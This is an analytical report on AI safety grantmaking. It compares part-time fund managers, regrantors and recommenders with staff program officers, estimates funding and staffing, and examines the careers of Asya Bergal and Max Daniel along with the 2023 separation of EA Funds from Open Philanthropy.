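# From part-time grantmaking to staff program officer jobs in AI safety

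## Part-time and staff grantmaking in AI safety

AI safety grantmaking means deciding which people and projects get philanthropic money to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The money pays for technical research, policy work and programs that bring new people into the field. Most of it comes from a few very rich donors, who mostly lack the time to read hundreds of proposals and so rely on other people's judgement.

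Some grantmakers in AI safety are staff, whom a funder employs mainly to find, investigate and recommend grants. A program officer is a staff grantmaker responsible for part of the funder's portfolio. Part-time grantmakers do similar work for a few hours a week, or a few weeks a year, alongside a main job in research, writing or running an organisation. A few of them later took staff jobs, most visibly at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. There is little public evidence on whether the part-time work prepared them for the staff job or mainly brought them to the employer's notice. It consists of a few careers, some first-hand accounts, and funders' own statements about whom they want to hire.

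A grant goes through much the same steps whoever handles it. Somebody proposes a project, a grantmaker reads the proposal and asks questions, and somebody with authority over the money approves or rejects it. Then a legal entity checks that the payment is lawful and sends it. The differences are in who holds the authority and how much time they have. A hypothetical applicant can illustrate them. This researcher has just finished a PhD and wants $80,000 to spend a year working on ways to tell when a language model is lying.

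### A fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which ran from 2017 to August 2026, pooled donations from the public, and a small team of fund managers chose the grants. It was part of EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It specialised in grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers evaluated applications through a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion, then sent their recommendations to CEA for due diligence (*April 2019 grant decisions*, 2019). So CEA could still stop a grant on legal or charitable grounds, but the managers judged the quality of the research.

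Applicants had decent odds of funding, and the grants were small. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. They funded 37.4% of all applications, or half of those that weren't quickly rejected at the start. These figures imply roughly 870 applications in sixteen months, or about 55 a month, for a team whose members mostly had other jobs.

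The Long-Term Future Fund used part-time grantmakers because it wanted people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they hoped to fund. Its lead, Caleb Parikh, conceded when the fund closed that small grants benefit from dedicated, full-time attention. He doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep views about the field.

### A regrantor on Manifund

Austin Chen, previously of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, founded the online funding platform Manifund in 2023. A donor gives a regrantor a budget, and the regrantor chooses which projects to fund without a vote. A regrantor who liked our researcher's plan could put in $20,000 within days and publish their reasons, and the researcher would look for the other $60,000 elsewhere.

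The regrantors began as unpaid volunteers, so they largely chose their own hours. Some had modest budgets. In 2023 Chen and a colleague each had $50,000, partly so that they could test their own website by using it. A few weeks after handing out the first budgets, the team found that regrantors were spending more slowly than expected, perhaps because they were busy and the work was unpaid and had no deadline. In 2025 Manifund moved an estimated $6 million through 234 grants, averaging about $26,000 each, though some of the money came from other funders using the platform to make their payments.

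### A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds, mainly for one donor, Jaan Tallinn. He was a founding engineer at Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic (Shapira, 2026, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*). Recommenders evaluate the applications, and Tallinn makes the final decision.

Our researcher would normally first have to win a "speculation grant", an advance from someone the fund has given a budget for early grants. Recommenders can let an application proceed without one, but applicants shouldn't count on it. The researcher would probably also need a charity willing to receive the money on their behalf.

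The next step is the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each recommender tells the software how valuable the first dollars to a project would be, and how quickly that value falls as the project gets more. The software simulates the recommenders taking turns, each giving the next slice of money to the project where, by their own numbers, it would add the most value. Tallinn enters the same kind of numbers about the recommenders, which determine how much money each one allocates in the simulation. He might place a high value on the first million dollars allocated by one recommender and very little on the first million allocated by another. Recommenders discuss and revise their numbers during the round, and Tallinn can adjust the results at the end.

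The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows the result for each organisation. Six of the twelve recommenders worked on the main track, three on the fairness track and three on the freedom track. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, got $192,000 from the main track, $265,000 from the freedom track and $15,000 from the fairness track. A simulated recommender, which averaged all twelve people's numbers, added $76,000. Of the $548,000 total, $120,000 was a speculation grant already due to METR, and the rest was a matching pledge, conditional on METR raising money from other donors.

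The round's recommendations came to $34.33 million, and single grants ran from $15,950 to just over $2 million. These are much larger sums than a Long-Term Future Fund manager usually handled, and recommenders evaluate them in surprisingly little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that each recommender is officially expected to spend 30 hours, and that he has always spent more, sometimes several times more. The 2026 round had over 200 applications even after the first filter, so 30 hours would allow about nine minutes for each.

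Nobody can investigate a research program from scratch in nine minutes. Mowshowitz already knew many of the applicants, which is surely why the arrangement is workable. Recommenders bring years of knowledge about the field and spend the 30 hours applying it. An applicant whom none of them has heard of therefore starts at a disadvantage, though the fund publishes no figures on its size.

### A staff program officer

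Coefficient Giving mostly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. A staff grantmaker there investigates a proposal and writes a recommendation, which someone more senior approves. *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a summer 2026 job advertisement from Coefficient Giving, describes an investigation as a practical research project on whether to fund something and how much to give.

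The same advertisement sets out three steps of the job ladder:

- Senior program associates investigate opportunities and develop new ideas for grants, for total pay of $189,000 a year.
- Associate program officers work with more autonomy and own smaller areas of the team's strategy, for $254,000.
- Program officers own a significant part of that strategy, design new funding programs or manage several people, for $280,000.

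These are full-time jobs in Washington, and Coefficient Giving expects each new AI policy grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. By a rough count, it made 226 public AI safety grants worth $400 million in 2025, an average of around $1.8 million each.

Our researcher's $80,000 is small for many institutional funders. EA Funds observes that many of them don't serve applicants who need a first cheque of around $25,000, and $80,000 isn't far above that. A staff grantmaker who liked the idea might still fund it through an open call for proposals, or might try to change it by adding a second researcher, extending it to two years, or releasing the second half of the money only if the first half produces something. Staff grantmakers also find founders for projects that nobody has proposed, which part-time arrangements leave less room for.

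The only figure to hand for how long one staff grant takes is an old, rough guess of 13 to 75 hours by an Open Philanthropy employee, which CEA reported in a writeup of its own small grants program. CEA had by then spent about 740 staff hours giving away £500,000, much of that time on building the system, so small grants made by a new team can take a lot of labour.

At the nominal 30 hours each, the twelve recommenders of 2025 would have directed about $95,000 per hour of work, compared with about $17,000 for a staff grantmaker who directs $30 million in a working year of 1,800 hours. The real gap is smaller, since recommenders work more than their nominal hours and other people filter the applications for them, but a part-time grantmaker can still hold a great deal of grant authority while doing rather little investigating.

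### How much money, and how many grantmakers

The table below draws on a summer 2026 bulletin of AI safety funders. All its figures are estimates, many of them best guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders also give through one another.

| Funder | What it is | Moved in 2025 (est.) | Expected in 2026 (est.) | Full-time-equivalent staff (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
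| Coefficient Giving | Funder with a large grantmaking staff | $400M | $1B | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organiser of grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M | 8 |
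| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform where donors share evaluators | $0 | $20M | 2 |
| Manifund | Public platform with regrantors | $6M | $6M | 1 |

On these numbers the total roughly triples in a year, from about $540 million to nearly $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of it. The forecast depends on AI companies staying valuable. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, so a crash in the industry could shrink AI safety budgets.

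The staff column adds up to 106. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, estimated a much lower total of 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide. He called this a low-confidence estimate from about twenty minutes' work in March 2026.

The two counts can't be measuring the same thing, because Coefficient Giving's 70 is already above Hazell's upper limit for everyone. Hazell counted only the work of investigating and recommending grants, while the bulletin counts a funder's AI safety staff, which presumably includes managers and operations people. Adding program leaders, advisers and people in related roles brought Hazell's figure to 70 to 90, which closes much of the gap. Hiring between March and the summer may explain some of the rest, and so may guesswork.

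Part-time grantmakers also barely add to a count of full-time equivalents. Twelve recommenders working 30 hours each add up to about a fifth of one full-time job, but they influenced where $34 million went. A count of who holds grant authority in AI safety should therefore include the number of people as well as their hours.

### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund and what followed

In August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced that they were stepping back, mostly to do other work they thought more valuable, and that the fund would close. According to EA Funds, it had made over 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The managers chose not to pass the name to a new team because they thought the fund's track record reflected particular people's judgement and new grantmakers should earn their own track record.

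EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. The new fund covers many of the same areas, with grants typically below $150,000, but unlike the old fund, it has a full-time head. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation, runs it, and at launch he was hiring an associate program officer to spend over 80% of their time on grants. EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund had grown after its head went full-time, and EA Funds credits the growth mainly to her and the team she hired. Our researcher can still apply to the new fund, where a professional grantmaker will read the application.

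The old managers' part-time work moved elsewhere. They kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, to distribute mainly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest went to the new fund as a seed grant. (The published round figures, about $2 million and about $1 million, look more like two-thirds and one-third.)

Oliver Habryka, one of those managers, also runs the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong. His project Lightcone Commons uses the S-process but opens it to any donor giving away $100,000 or more a year. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if one is giving away $3 million and the other $1 million, they pay $75,000 and $25,000 of a $100,000 grant.

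Lightcone Commons calls its recommenders evaluators and does not require them to look at every application. It asks them for at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 in each quarterly round. It pays them 2% of the money donors route through them, so an evaluator who steers $2 million earns $40,000. The first group included Habryka, Parikh, Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI alignment. Donors could also give out budgets for immediate grants, much as on Manifund.

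Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it, and Moskovitz tentatively planned to give about $5 million, so the two richest donors in AI safety were now partly following the same part-time evaluators. Recommendations were due by 23 October 2026, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided. The next recommendations are due around 23 January 2027.

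## Two fund chairs who joined Open Philanthropy

Asya Bergal and Max Daniel made the two best-documented moves from part-time to staff grantmaking. Each took a job at Open Philanthropy while still chairing a fund at EA Funds. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, gave the dates in an August 2023 post, *EA Funds organisational update*.

| | Asya Bergal | Max Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Infrastructure Fund |
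| Joined the fund | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Became chair | February 2021 | Mid-2021 |
| Joined Open Philanthropy | April 2021 | November 2022 |
| Left the chair | October 2023 (planned) | 2 August 2023 |
| Fund work before the staff job | 10 months | 20 months |
| Time in both jobs | About 30 months | 9 months |

Both continued their fund work as volunteers. By 2021, EA Funds had begun offering its managers $40 an hour, but those also employed by Open Philanthropy worked unpaid. Bergal (2023) writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that managers there generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, so even at ten hours a volunteer gave up only about $20,000 a year.

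The two chairs changed their main jobs when they joined Open Philanthropy but kept their part-time fund work. They gave up the fund work later, when the two organisations decided they wanted more distance from each other.

### Asya Bergal

When Bergal became chair, she was a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. She had also been a trader and software engineer at a cryptocurrency hedge fund, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and a seasonal research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which later hired her again.

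The Long-Term Future Fund was small when she arrived, with five managers, including her, handling around 50 applications in each of three rounds a year. Ten months would cover two or three rounds, so the five managers would have shared roughly 100 to 150 applications.

She became chair through a private hiring process that ran from December 2020 to February 2021 and drew 66 new candidates. Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere (2021) announced the results on 23 March in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*. They added that Bergal had recently accepted a role at Open Philanthropy and that they expected the benefits of the dual appointment to outweigh the downsides, though they didn't specify either.

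She started as a program associate. In a staff announcement that June, Gabriela Romero (2021), in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research (2021)*, quotes Bergal on how much she enjoyed helping with the basic thinking behind Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking. At one point while she was chair, Bergal's forum profile divided her time equally between AI and building the effective altruism community. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and much of AI safety's early funding came through it.)

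By August 2026, more than five years after she joined, Coefficient Giving's staff page listed her as an associate program officer, one rank below program officer. She was on the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team, which funds efforts to bring people into work on AI and other large-scale dangers.

### Max Daniel

The EA Infrastructure Fund supports the effective altruism community, for example by funding local groups, research into which problems deserve priority, and platforms that help people donate. It is not an AI safety fund, but Daniel's case belongs here because nearly everything else about it matches Bergal's. EA Funds chose both in the same hiring process, both worked on the same kind of part-time committee, and both joined the same Open Philanthropy team under the same supervisor. Daniel did twice as much fund work as Bergal before taking the staff job, so his case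 is more informative about whether the fund work mattered.

When Daniel joined the fund, he was a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he helped run a program for early-career researchers. He was later chief of staff to the philosopher Will MacAskill during work on the book *What We Owe the Future*.

Explaining why EA Funds made Daniel chair, Vollmer, then its executive director, said he and his colleagues had been impressed by Daniel's grant evaluations, public communication and thinking about the fund's strategy. Daniel clearly earned more responsibility by doing part-time grantmaking well, but that responsibility was at the fund and came over a year before Open Philanthropy hired him.

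An early version of Open Philanthropy's staff page listed Daniel as a senior program associate. By April 2026 Coefficient Giving listed him as senior program officer for "Short Timelines Special Projects". In the field, "short timelines" refers to the view that extremely capable AI will arrive within a few years. His forum profile also describes him as the organisation's chief of staff. Daniel rose further than the other chair. The fund he had chaired was not about AI safety, but his later title suggests that he moved into that work.

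### What the dates can show about cause

The dates make it unlikely that Bergal's fund work led to a staff job, although the table could be read that way.

Her time as chair can't have counted for much in Open Philanthropy's decision to hire her. She became chair in February 2021 and had accepted the offer by 23 March, so Open Philanthropy had a few weeks at most to watch her do the job. If the hiring took a couple of months, as it easily can for such jobs, Open Philanthropy had perhaps half a year of ordinary fund managing to consider. It could also judge her by her research at AI Impacts, which was her main job, and by her earlier work at Open Philanthropy itself. Having already seen her work up close, it had less need to rely on her record at a part-time fund.

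The two selections may also have relied on some of the same evidence. Candidates for the 2021 fund positions had to complete work tests, including a grant evaluation, or submit existing work, which EA Funds said could include material from a previous Open Philanthropy application. One of the four committee members who made the appointments was Claire Zabel, who later supervised both Bergal and Daniel at Open Philanthropy. Members recused themselves from some decisions, so she may not have judged either of them. If two organisations share decision-makers and look for the same qualities, they will often pick the same person, whether or not the first job helps with the second.

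Open Philanthropy's descriptions of Bergal and Daniel don't mention the funds. Romero's announcement lists AI Impacts and the hedge fund as Bergal's previous work, and her 2026 staff page still does. Both versions of Daniel's page mention research and project management. The omission is weak evidence that the fund work was unimportant, since staff biographies are short and tend to list main jobs. Bergal was also still chairing the fund in 2021, so it would have been odd to list it under "previously".

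As far as is known, neither Open Philanthropy nor the two people it hired have said publicly why it hired them. Bergal has written that reading the fund's applications helped her understand what there was to fund, but she was describing how useful that work was once she had the job.

Fund work more plausibly helped Daniel. He had done it for twenty months, over a year of that as chair, and by then Open Philanthropy was funding a good part of his fund's grants. Zabel met regularly with Parikh about how EA Funds was doing. Someone at Open Philanthropy had very likely formed a view of how Daniel made grants. But he had also spent years in research and management at organisations that its staff knew well, and he might have got the job on that record without joining the fund.

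### Money and supervision

Open Philanthropy already had ties to both funds before it hired their chairs. It was a major donor to both between 2021 and 2023. It supported them in February 2022 and later recommended a further $4,929,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund to give away. In the year before the separation, it also paid the whole operating budget of EA Funds, which Parikh put at roughly $700,000 a year for all four funds.

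Zabel connected the organisations in three ways:

- As a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, she supervised Bergal and Daniel.
- She sat on the board of the Effective Ventures Foundation in the UK, the charity of which EA Funds was legally a part.
- She met Parikh regularly and advised him on day-to-day matters and on strategy.

A chair who wanted to take a fund in a direction Open Philanthropy disliked would therefore have been disagreeing with their employer, which was also a large donor. The chair's boss would also have been on the board above the fund. There's no public example of Zabel or anyone else using this position to change a grant. Parikh said that Open Philanthropy's money came with minimal restrictions, that most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from elsewhere, and that Open Philanthropy as an organisation saw little of what EA Funds did. The exceptions he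 named were Bergal and Daniel, who were on Open Philanthropy's staff and saw a lot.

But people can follow a funder's views without being ordered to. Parikh described several conversations with fund managers who thought they should give more weight to Open Philanthropy's opinion in funding decisions. He disagreed, and so did the Open Philanthropy grantmaker evaluating EA Funds.

In a question-and-answer thread on CEA's online forum in September 2023, Linchuan Zhang, another Long-Term Future Fund manager, said the fund had tried to some degree to roughly match Open Philanthropy's bar (the quality a project needs to get funded) in about 2021 and 2022. This was part of an attempt to have one standard across funders. Zhang said the fund had also spent less time on organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported, because Open Philanthropy didn't want to fund the same organisation both directly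 and through the fund.

One argument for a common bar is that if one funder accepts projects that another rejects as too weak, moving money from the first to the second would do more good, at least by the second funder's standards. But funders can be wrong, and a funder that copies another's bar is less likely to catch the other's mistakes. Bergal's dual role and the money may both have contributed to the common bar, but their effects can't be separated because both were present for almost the whole period Zhang describes.

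### The separation of August 2023

Parikh announced that both chairs were stepping down. Open Philanthropy and EA Funds had both grown keener on making EA Funds independent since late 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, shut down and left AI safety projects relying on fewer large funders. Open Philanthropy staff had proposed the first steps towards independence earlier in 2023.

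Parikh hoped that separation would bring a wider range of opinion into funding decisions and make small and medium-sized projects less dependent on a single funder. He thought people would become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that EA Funds would feel less beholden to it and freer to support work that Open Philanthropy found unpromising. Another reason for separating was that a mistake by one organisation would be less likely to damage the other.

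EA Funds said it was "unlikely to allow" anyone to chair one of its funds while working at Open Philanthropy, and added in a footnote that this was not a strong commitment. The rule did not stop Open Philanthropy's employees from serving as ordinary fund managers. In 2021 Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare program, was also a manager of EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund. Open Philanthropy could also keep hiring chairs, who would presumably have to resign from the fund when they joined.

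Parikh also stopped meeting Zabel and began reporting his progress to a board member who didn't work at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a six-month match, under which it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund.

Zabel explained that the match was meant to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy who thought the funds were worth supporting. A match lets outside donors largely decide how much a fund receives, up to the cap, whereas Open Philanthropy sets the amount of a fixed grant itself. Open Philanthropy excluded anyone who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million to the wider field, because matching their donations might only make the funds dependent on another big donor. The funds also had to keep operating broadly as before.

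Although the plan was for the Long-Term Future Fund to become independent, the two-to-one match meant that Open Philanthropy would at first pay for a larger share of its budget. Parikh expected the fund to raise about $120,000 a month from the public, which the match would bring to $360,000. Two-thirds of that would come from Open Philanthropy, more than its historical share. Outsiders would, however, have more say over the size of the budget.

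Parikh also thought the budget would be too small. He believed the Long-Term Future Fund could give $1 million a month to projects above its bar, and expected it to fall $640,000 short each month. He expected the EA Infrastructure Fund to have $200,000 a month after matching, against $800,000 of worthwhile projects. His other concerns were that EA Funds would have to spend much more of its time raising money and that new chairs would be hard to find.

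Fundraising went better than he expected. By 21 December 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had used up its whole match, which implies that other donors gave $1.75 million in under five months. He had forecast $720,000 in six months. The EA Infrastructure Fund had drawn $1.3 million in matching money, which implies about $650,000 from other donors, against a forecast of roughly $400,000. The funds evidently didn't need an Open Philanthropy employee as chair to attract donations, though the match, which added $2 for every $1 donated, must have helped.

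### What each side gained and lost

The Long-Term Future Fund seems to have benefited surprisingly little from having its chair on Open Philanthropy's staff. Parikh said in the September thread that the arrangement had "helped less than one might naively think". His impression was that Open Philanthropy didn't want to commit to evaluating applications that the fund liked but couldn't afford. Open Philanthropy was also short of grantmakers, as Bergal pointed out.

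Open Philanthropy probably gained more. Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the Long-Term Future Fund's stronger applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. As the fund's chair, she saw the other 90% and could use what she learned about them in her staff job. Zabel said the funds had often supported projects that seemed valuable to Open Philanthropy but that it had not come across. Habryka estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund had the equivalent of one and a half full-time people, and doubted that Open Philanthropy could take on the fund's work without more staff.

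The overlap also conflicted with a preference EA Funds had expressed in 2021, when Vollmer and Deere wrote that it seemed helpful to appoint fund managers who didn't already have money to direct, for instance as program officers at large foundations. If the same person has grant authority at two funders, an applicant who fails to convince her at one may well face the same doubts at the other. Other managers also evaluated applications, which reduced this risk, but the chair decided who evaluated what and often provided the second opinion.

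In a comment on Parikh's announcement, one longtime donor wrote that the two funds had looked like a "slush fund" through which Open Philanthropy and the parent charity could pay their friends. The donor gave no evidence of favouritism and later conceded that this impression might be outdated or unfair. But a fund that depends on public donations can lose money over such a suspicion even when it is wrong.

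It is harder to blame Open Philanthropy for the shortage of the chair's attention, because a chair employed at AI Impacts would have faced the same growth in applications. Bergal wrote that she had become a bottleneck as applications grew from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023.

When the overlap ended, both people stayed at Open Philanthropy. This was predictable, since few people would give up a full-time salary to keep a volunteer post. The larger funder therefore kept two experienced grantmakers whom EA Funds had helped to train, and EA Funds had to look for new chairs in what Parikh already considered a difficult market. He wrote that suitable candidates usually had other valuable things to do and that few people had any experience of making grants.

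Zhang described the search for Bergal's successor in *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (2023). The position offered $120,000 to $240,000 a year. The search seems to have ended without a hire. A commenter who asked about it roughly two years later had inferred this from the fund's website, and in 2026 the new director of EA Funds wrote in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that EA Funds was hiring full-time leadership. Parikh took over the EA Infrastructure Fund himself as interim chair, and in April 2026 EA Funds was advertising for a full-time head for that fund too.

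## How often the move happens, and why most do not make it

Bergal's and Daniel's careers show that a part-time grantmaker can become a staff grantmaker, but two examples are a poor guide to how often this happens. The share of part-time grantmakers who later take staff jobs is easy to confuse with the share of staff grantmakers who worked part-time first. Suppose 100 people make grants part-time, and five of them later take half of the field's ten staff jobs. Then 5% of the part-timers took staff jobs, but 50% of the staff came from part-time work.

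In AI safety, around one in ten part-time grantmakers seem to move into staff program officer jobs, and around one in ten program officers seem to have been part-time grantmakers first. The first rate is relevant to someone who has joined a part-time fund and hopes it will lead to a job, and the second to someone who wants the job and is deciding whether to join a fund first. Each estimate is based on so few people that the true rate could easily be half or double that.

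### How many part-time grantmakers took staff jobs

Public rosters and announcements name at least 32 people who made grants part-time for the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund or Manifund. The table leaves out people who were already staff, such as Parikh.

| Part-time role | People | Later took a staff grantmaking job |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund manager | Asya Bergal, Matthew Fallshaw, Adam Gleave, Oliver Habryka, Evan Hubinger, Becca Kagan, Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Linchuan Zhang | Bergal, Zhang |
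| Long-Term Future Fund guest manager only | Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen | None known |
| EA Infrastructure Fund manager or guest manager | Michael Aird, Max Daniel, Michelle Hutchinson, Buck Shlegeris | Aird, Daniel |
| Manifund regrantor | Marcus Abramovitch, Renan Araujo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Joel Becker, Tamay Besiroglu, Dan Hendrycks, Marius Hobbhahn, Tristan Hume, Ryan Kidd, Thomas Larsen, Gavin Leech, Lauren Mangla, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo, Ethan Perez, Lisa Thiergart, Rachel Weinberg | None known |

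Gleave and Hubinger were Manifund regrantors too, but they appear only once. Four of the 32 people moved, or one in eight.

Zhang became a staff grantmaker without changing funds. He helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund while he was a senior researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang (2023) wrote that he was working on the fund roughly full-time, "at least temporarily". Austin Chen's notes on AI safety funders list him as its second full-time employee, alongside Parikh, with the other managers volunteering about ten hours a month. Zhang has since left and is a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

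Michael Aird took a longer route. His forum profile, *MichaelA*, lists him as a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund while he co-led Rethink Priorities' work on AI governance. He then went to RAND, a policy research institute, where he became an associate director of a center on AI and security and helped it grow to more than 100 people. Longview's page on him now lists him as AI program director, in charge of its AI grantmaking. Because he held the RAND job in between, it is hard to credit the guest managership with much of his move to Longview.

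One in eight may well be too high for AI safety. Aird is in the table partly because his later job made him worth looking up, and guest managers who stayed in research are harder to find. The table also includes four people from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which wasn't an AI safety fund. Without them, two of 28 people moved, and only one of the 28, Bergal, moved to a different funder (less than 4%).

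But it could also be too low, because several of the regrantors got their first budgets in 2025 and have had little time to move. One way to avoid both problems is to use complete rosters from several years ago, which nobody could have chosen based on later careers. *Long Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything*, from December 2020, lists five volunteer managers. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report (2021) lists three of those five as regular managers, along with three guests. Of these eight people, only Bergal is known to have taken a staff grantmaking job in the five years since. The EA Infrastructure Fund's team of March 2021 included three part-time managers, one of whom, Daniel, moved. Two out of eleven is 18%, but the rate would be 9% if Daniel had stayed in research.

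Staff grantmakers make up perhaps 2% to 4% of the full-time AI safety workforce, based on Hazell's figure of 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers and one forum commenter's extrapolation from older counts to about 1,400 people in the field. If one in eight part-time grantmakers moved to a staff job, they would be several times more likely than the average person in the field to hold one. On the strictest count, they would be no more likely. Even the higher rate wouldn't show that the part-time work helped, since funds chose these people because they were already well known and well regarded.

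The table omits many part-time grantmakers, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, the FTX Future Fund's regrantors, and the guest managers whom the Long-Term Future Fund took on after 2021. "None known" also doesn't mean that nobody made the move, especially for fund managers who left years ago and whose later careers are less well documented than those of the regrantors in the table.

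### How many staff grantmakers worked part-time first

The second table instead starts with 24 people who are or recently were staff grantmakers. Twenty worked on Coefficient Giving's AI teams or its capacity building team. Aird and Aidan O'Gara are from Longview, Oscar Delaney is from Macroscopic Ventures, and Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund.

| Background before the staff job | People | Number |
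|---|---|---|
| Documented part-time grantmaking | Michael Aird, Asya Bergal, Max Daniel | 3 |
| AI safety or policy research | Oscar Delaney, Matt MacDermott, Jake Mendel, Max Nadeau, Rohan Subramani | 5 |
| University, in some cases with a short fellowship or first job | Catherine Brewer, Aidan Ewart, Nick Gabrieli, Julian Hazell | 4 |
| Building or running AI safety organisations | Ryan Fugate, Ben Goldhaber, Erin Robertson | 3 |
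| Research inside Coefficient Giving or at GiveWell | Peter Favaloro, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, Claire Zabel | 3 |
| Consulting, government, journalism or technology companies | Abbey Chaver, Will Henshall, Ed Williams | 3 |
| Research at the charity Giving What We Can | Michael Townsend | 1 |
| Another funder | Lowe Lundin | 1 |
| Not known | Aidan O'Gara | 1 |

Three out of 24 is again one in eight, or one in ten at Coefficient Giving alone.

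Lundin might be a fourth. His job at Astralis Foundation looks like an ordinary staff post. Before that, he worked at Meta Charity Funders, a donor network, but it is unclear whether that work was part-time. If it was, the rate rises to one in six.

The true rate could be higher still, because staff biographies are an unreliable record of part-time grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's pages for Bergal and Daniel omit the funds they chaired, and Longview's page for Aird omits his guest managership, although it lists a board seat, an advisory role and an affiliation with a research centre. Using biographies alone would therefore miss all three documented cases and give a rate of zero. The other 21 people's biographies could have similar gaps. None of these people is in the first table, but a former recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, wouldn't appear in either the table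 or the biographies.

The sample also covers less than a third of Coefficient Giving's estimated 70 AI safety staff. It leaves out Luke Muehlhauser, who has long run its AI governance grantmaking, and the US policy team that Coefficient Giving recruited Caleb Watney to lead in 2026. It also leaves out operations staff and a research fellow, Tanae Rao, who mostly works on choosing new causes.

Fourteen of the twenty people at Coefficient Giving joined in August 2023 or later, and none of the fourteen is known to have made grants part-time first. Bergal and Daniel had both arrived by November 2022, when the organisation was smaller and had much closer ties to EA Funds. As its AI teams grew, they seem to have hired almost entirely people who had not been part-time grantmakers.

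### Staff hired without part-time experience

Research is the most common background among the 24. Coefficient Giving hired Jake Mendel in November 2024 from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and he is now a senior program officer. MATS's listing for a fellowship on the technical team, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, describes Max Nadeau as a program officer who previously researched robustness and interpretability. Matt MacDermott joined in January 2026 from the AI safety organisation LawZero, and Rohan Subramani joined in May 2026 from Aether, a research group he had founded.

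Some hires had managed people and projects. Erin Robertson founded the charity Arcadia Impact and spent three and a half years there before Coefficient Giving hired her, during which it grew from two employees to more than twenty. Ben Goldhaber had set up new organisations at the Future of Life Foundation, and Ryan Fugate had been director of operations at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Starting a charity or running its operations involves judging people and budgets, although it isn't grantmaking.

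Peter Favaloro and Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, the two directors of Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety program, are not AI researchers or former fund managers. Favaloro used to oversee the organisation's research into which global risks to prioritise. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan has a doctorate in economics and did similar research, mostly on global health. Claire Zabel, who supervised both Bergal and Daniel, had been a research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell.

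Others had less closely related backgrounds. Will Henshall had been an editorial fellow at *TIME* and a consultant. Ed Williams had worked on data center policy in the British civil service, Abbey Chaver had managed products at startups, and Michael Townsend had been a researcher at Giving What We Can and a professional poker player.

Muehlhauser also hired people very early in their careers. In a discussion of a 2026 hiring round, he said that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, or during or after graduate school. He said four people on his own team, Trevor, Julian, Nick and Catherine, had each moved a great deal of money and contributed to the team's strategy within 18 months. He gave only first names, but three match Julian Hazell, Nick Gabrieli and Catherine Brewer. In January 2026 the technical team made a similar hire, Aidan Ewart, who had been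 an undergraduate and then an Anthropic fellow.

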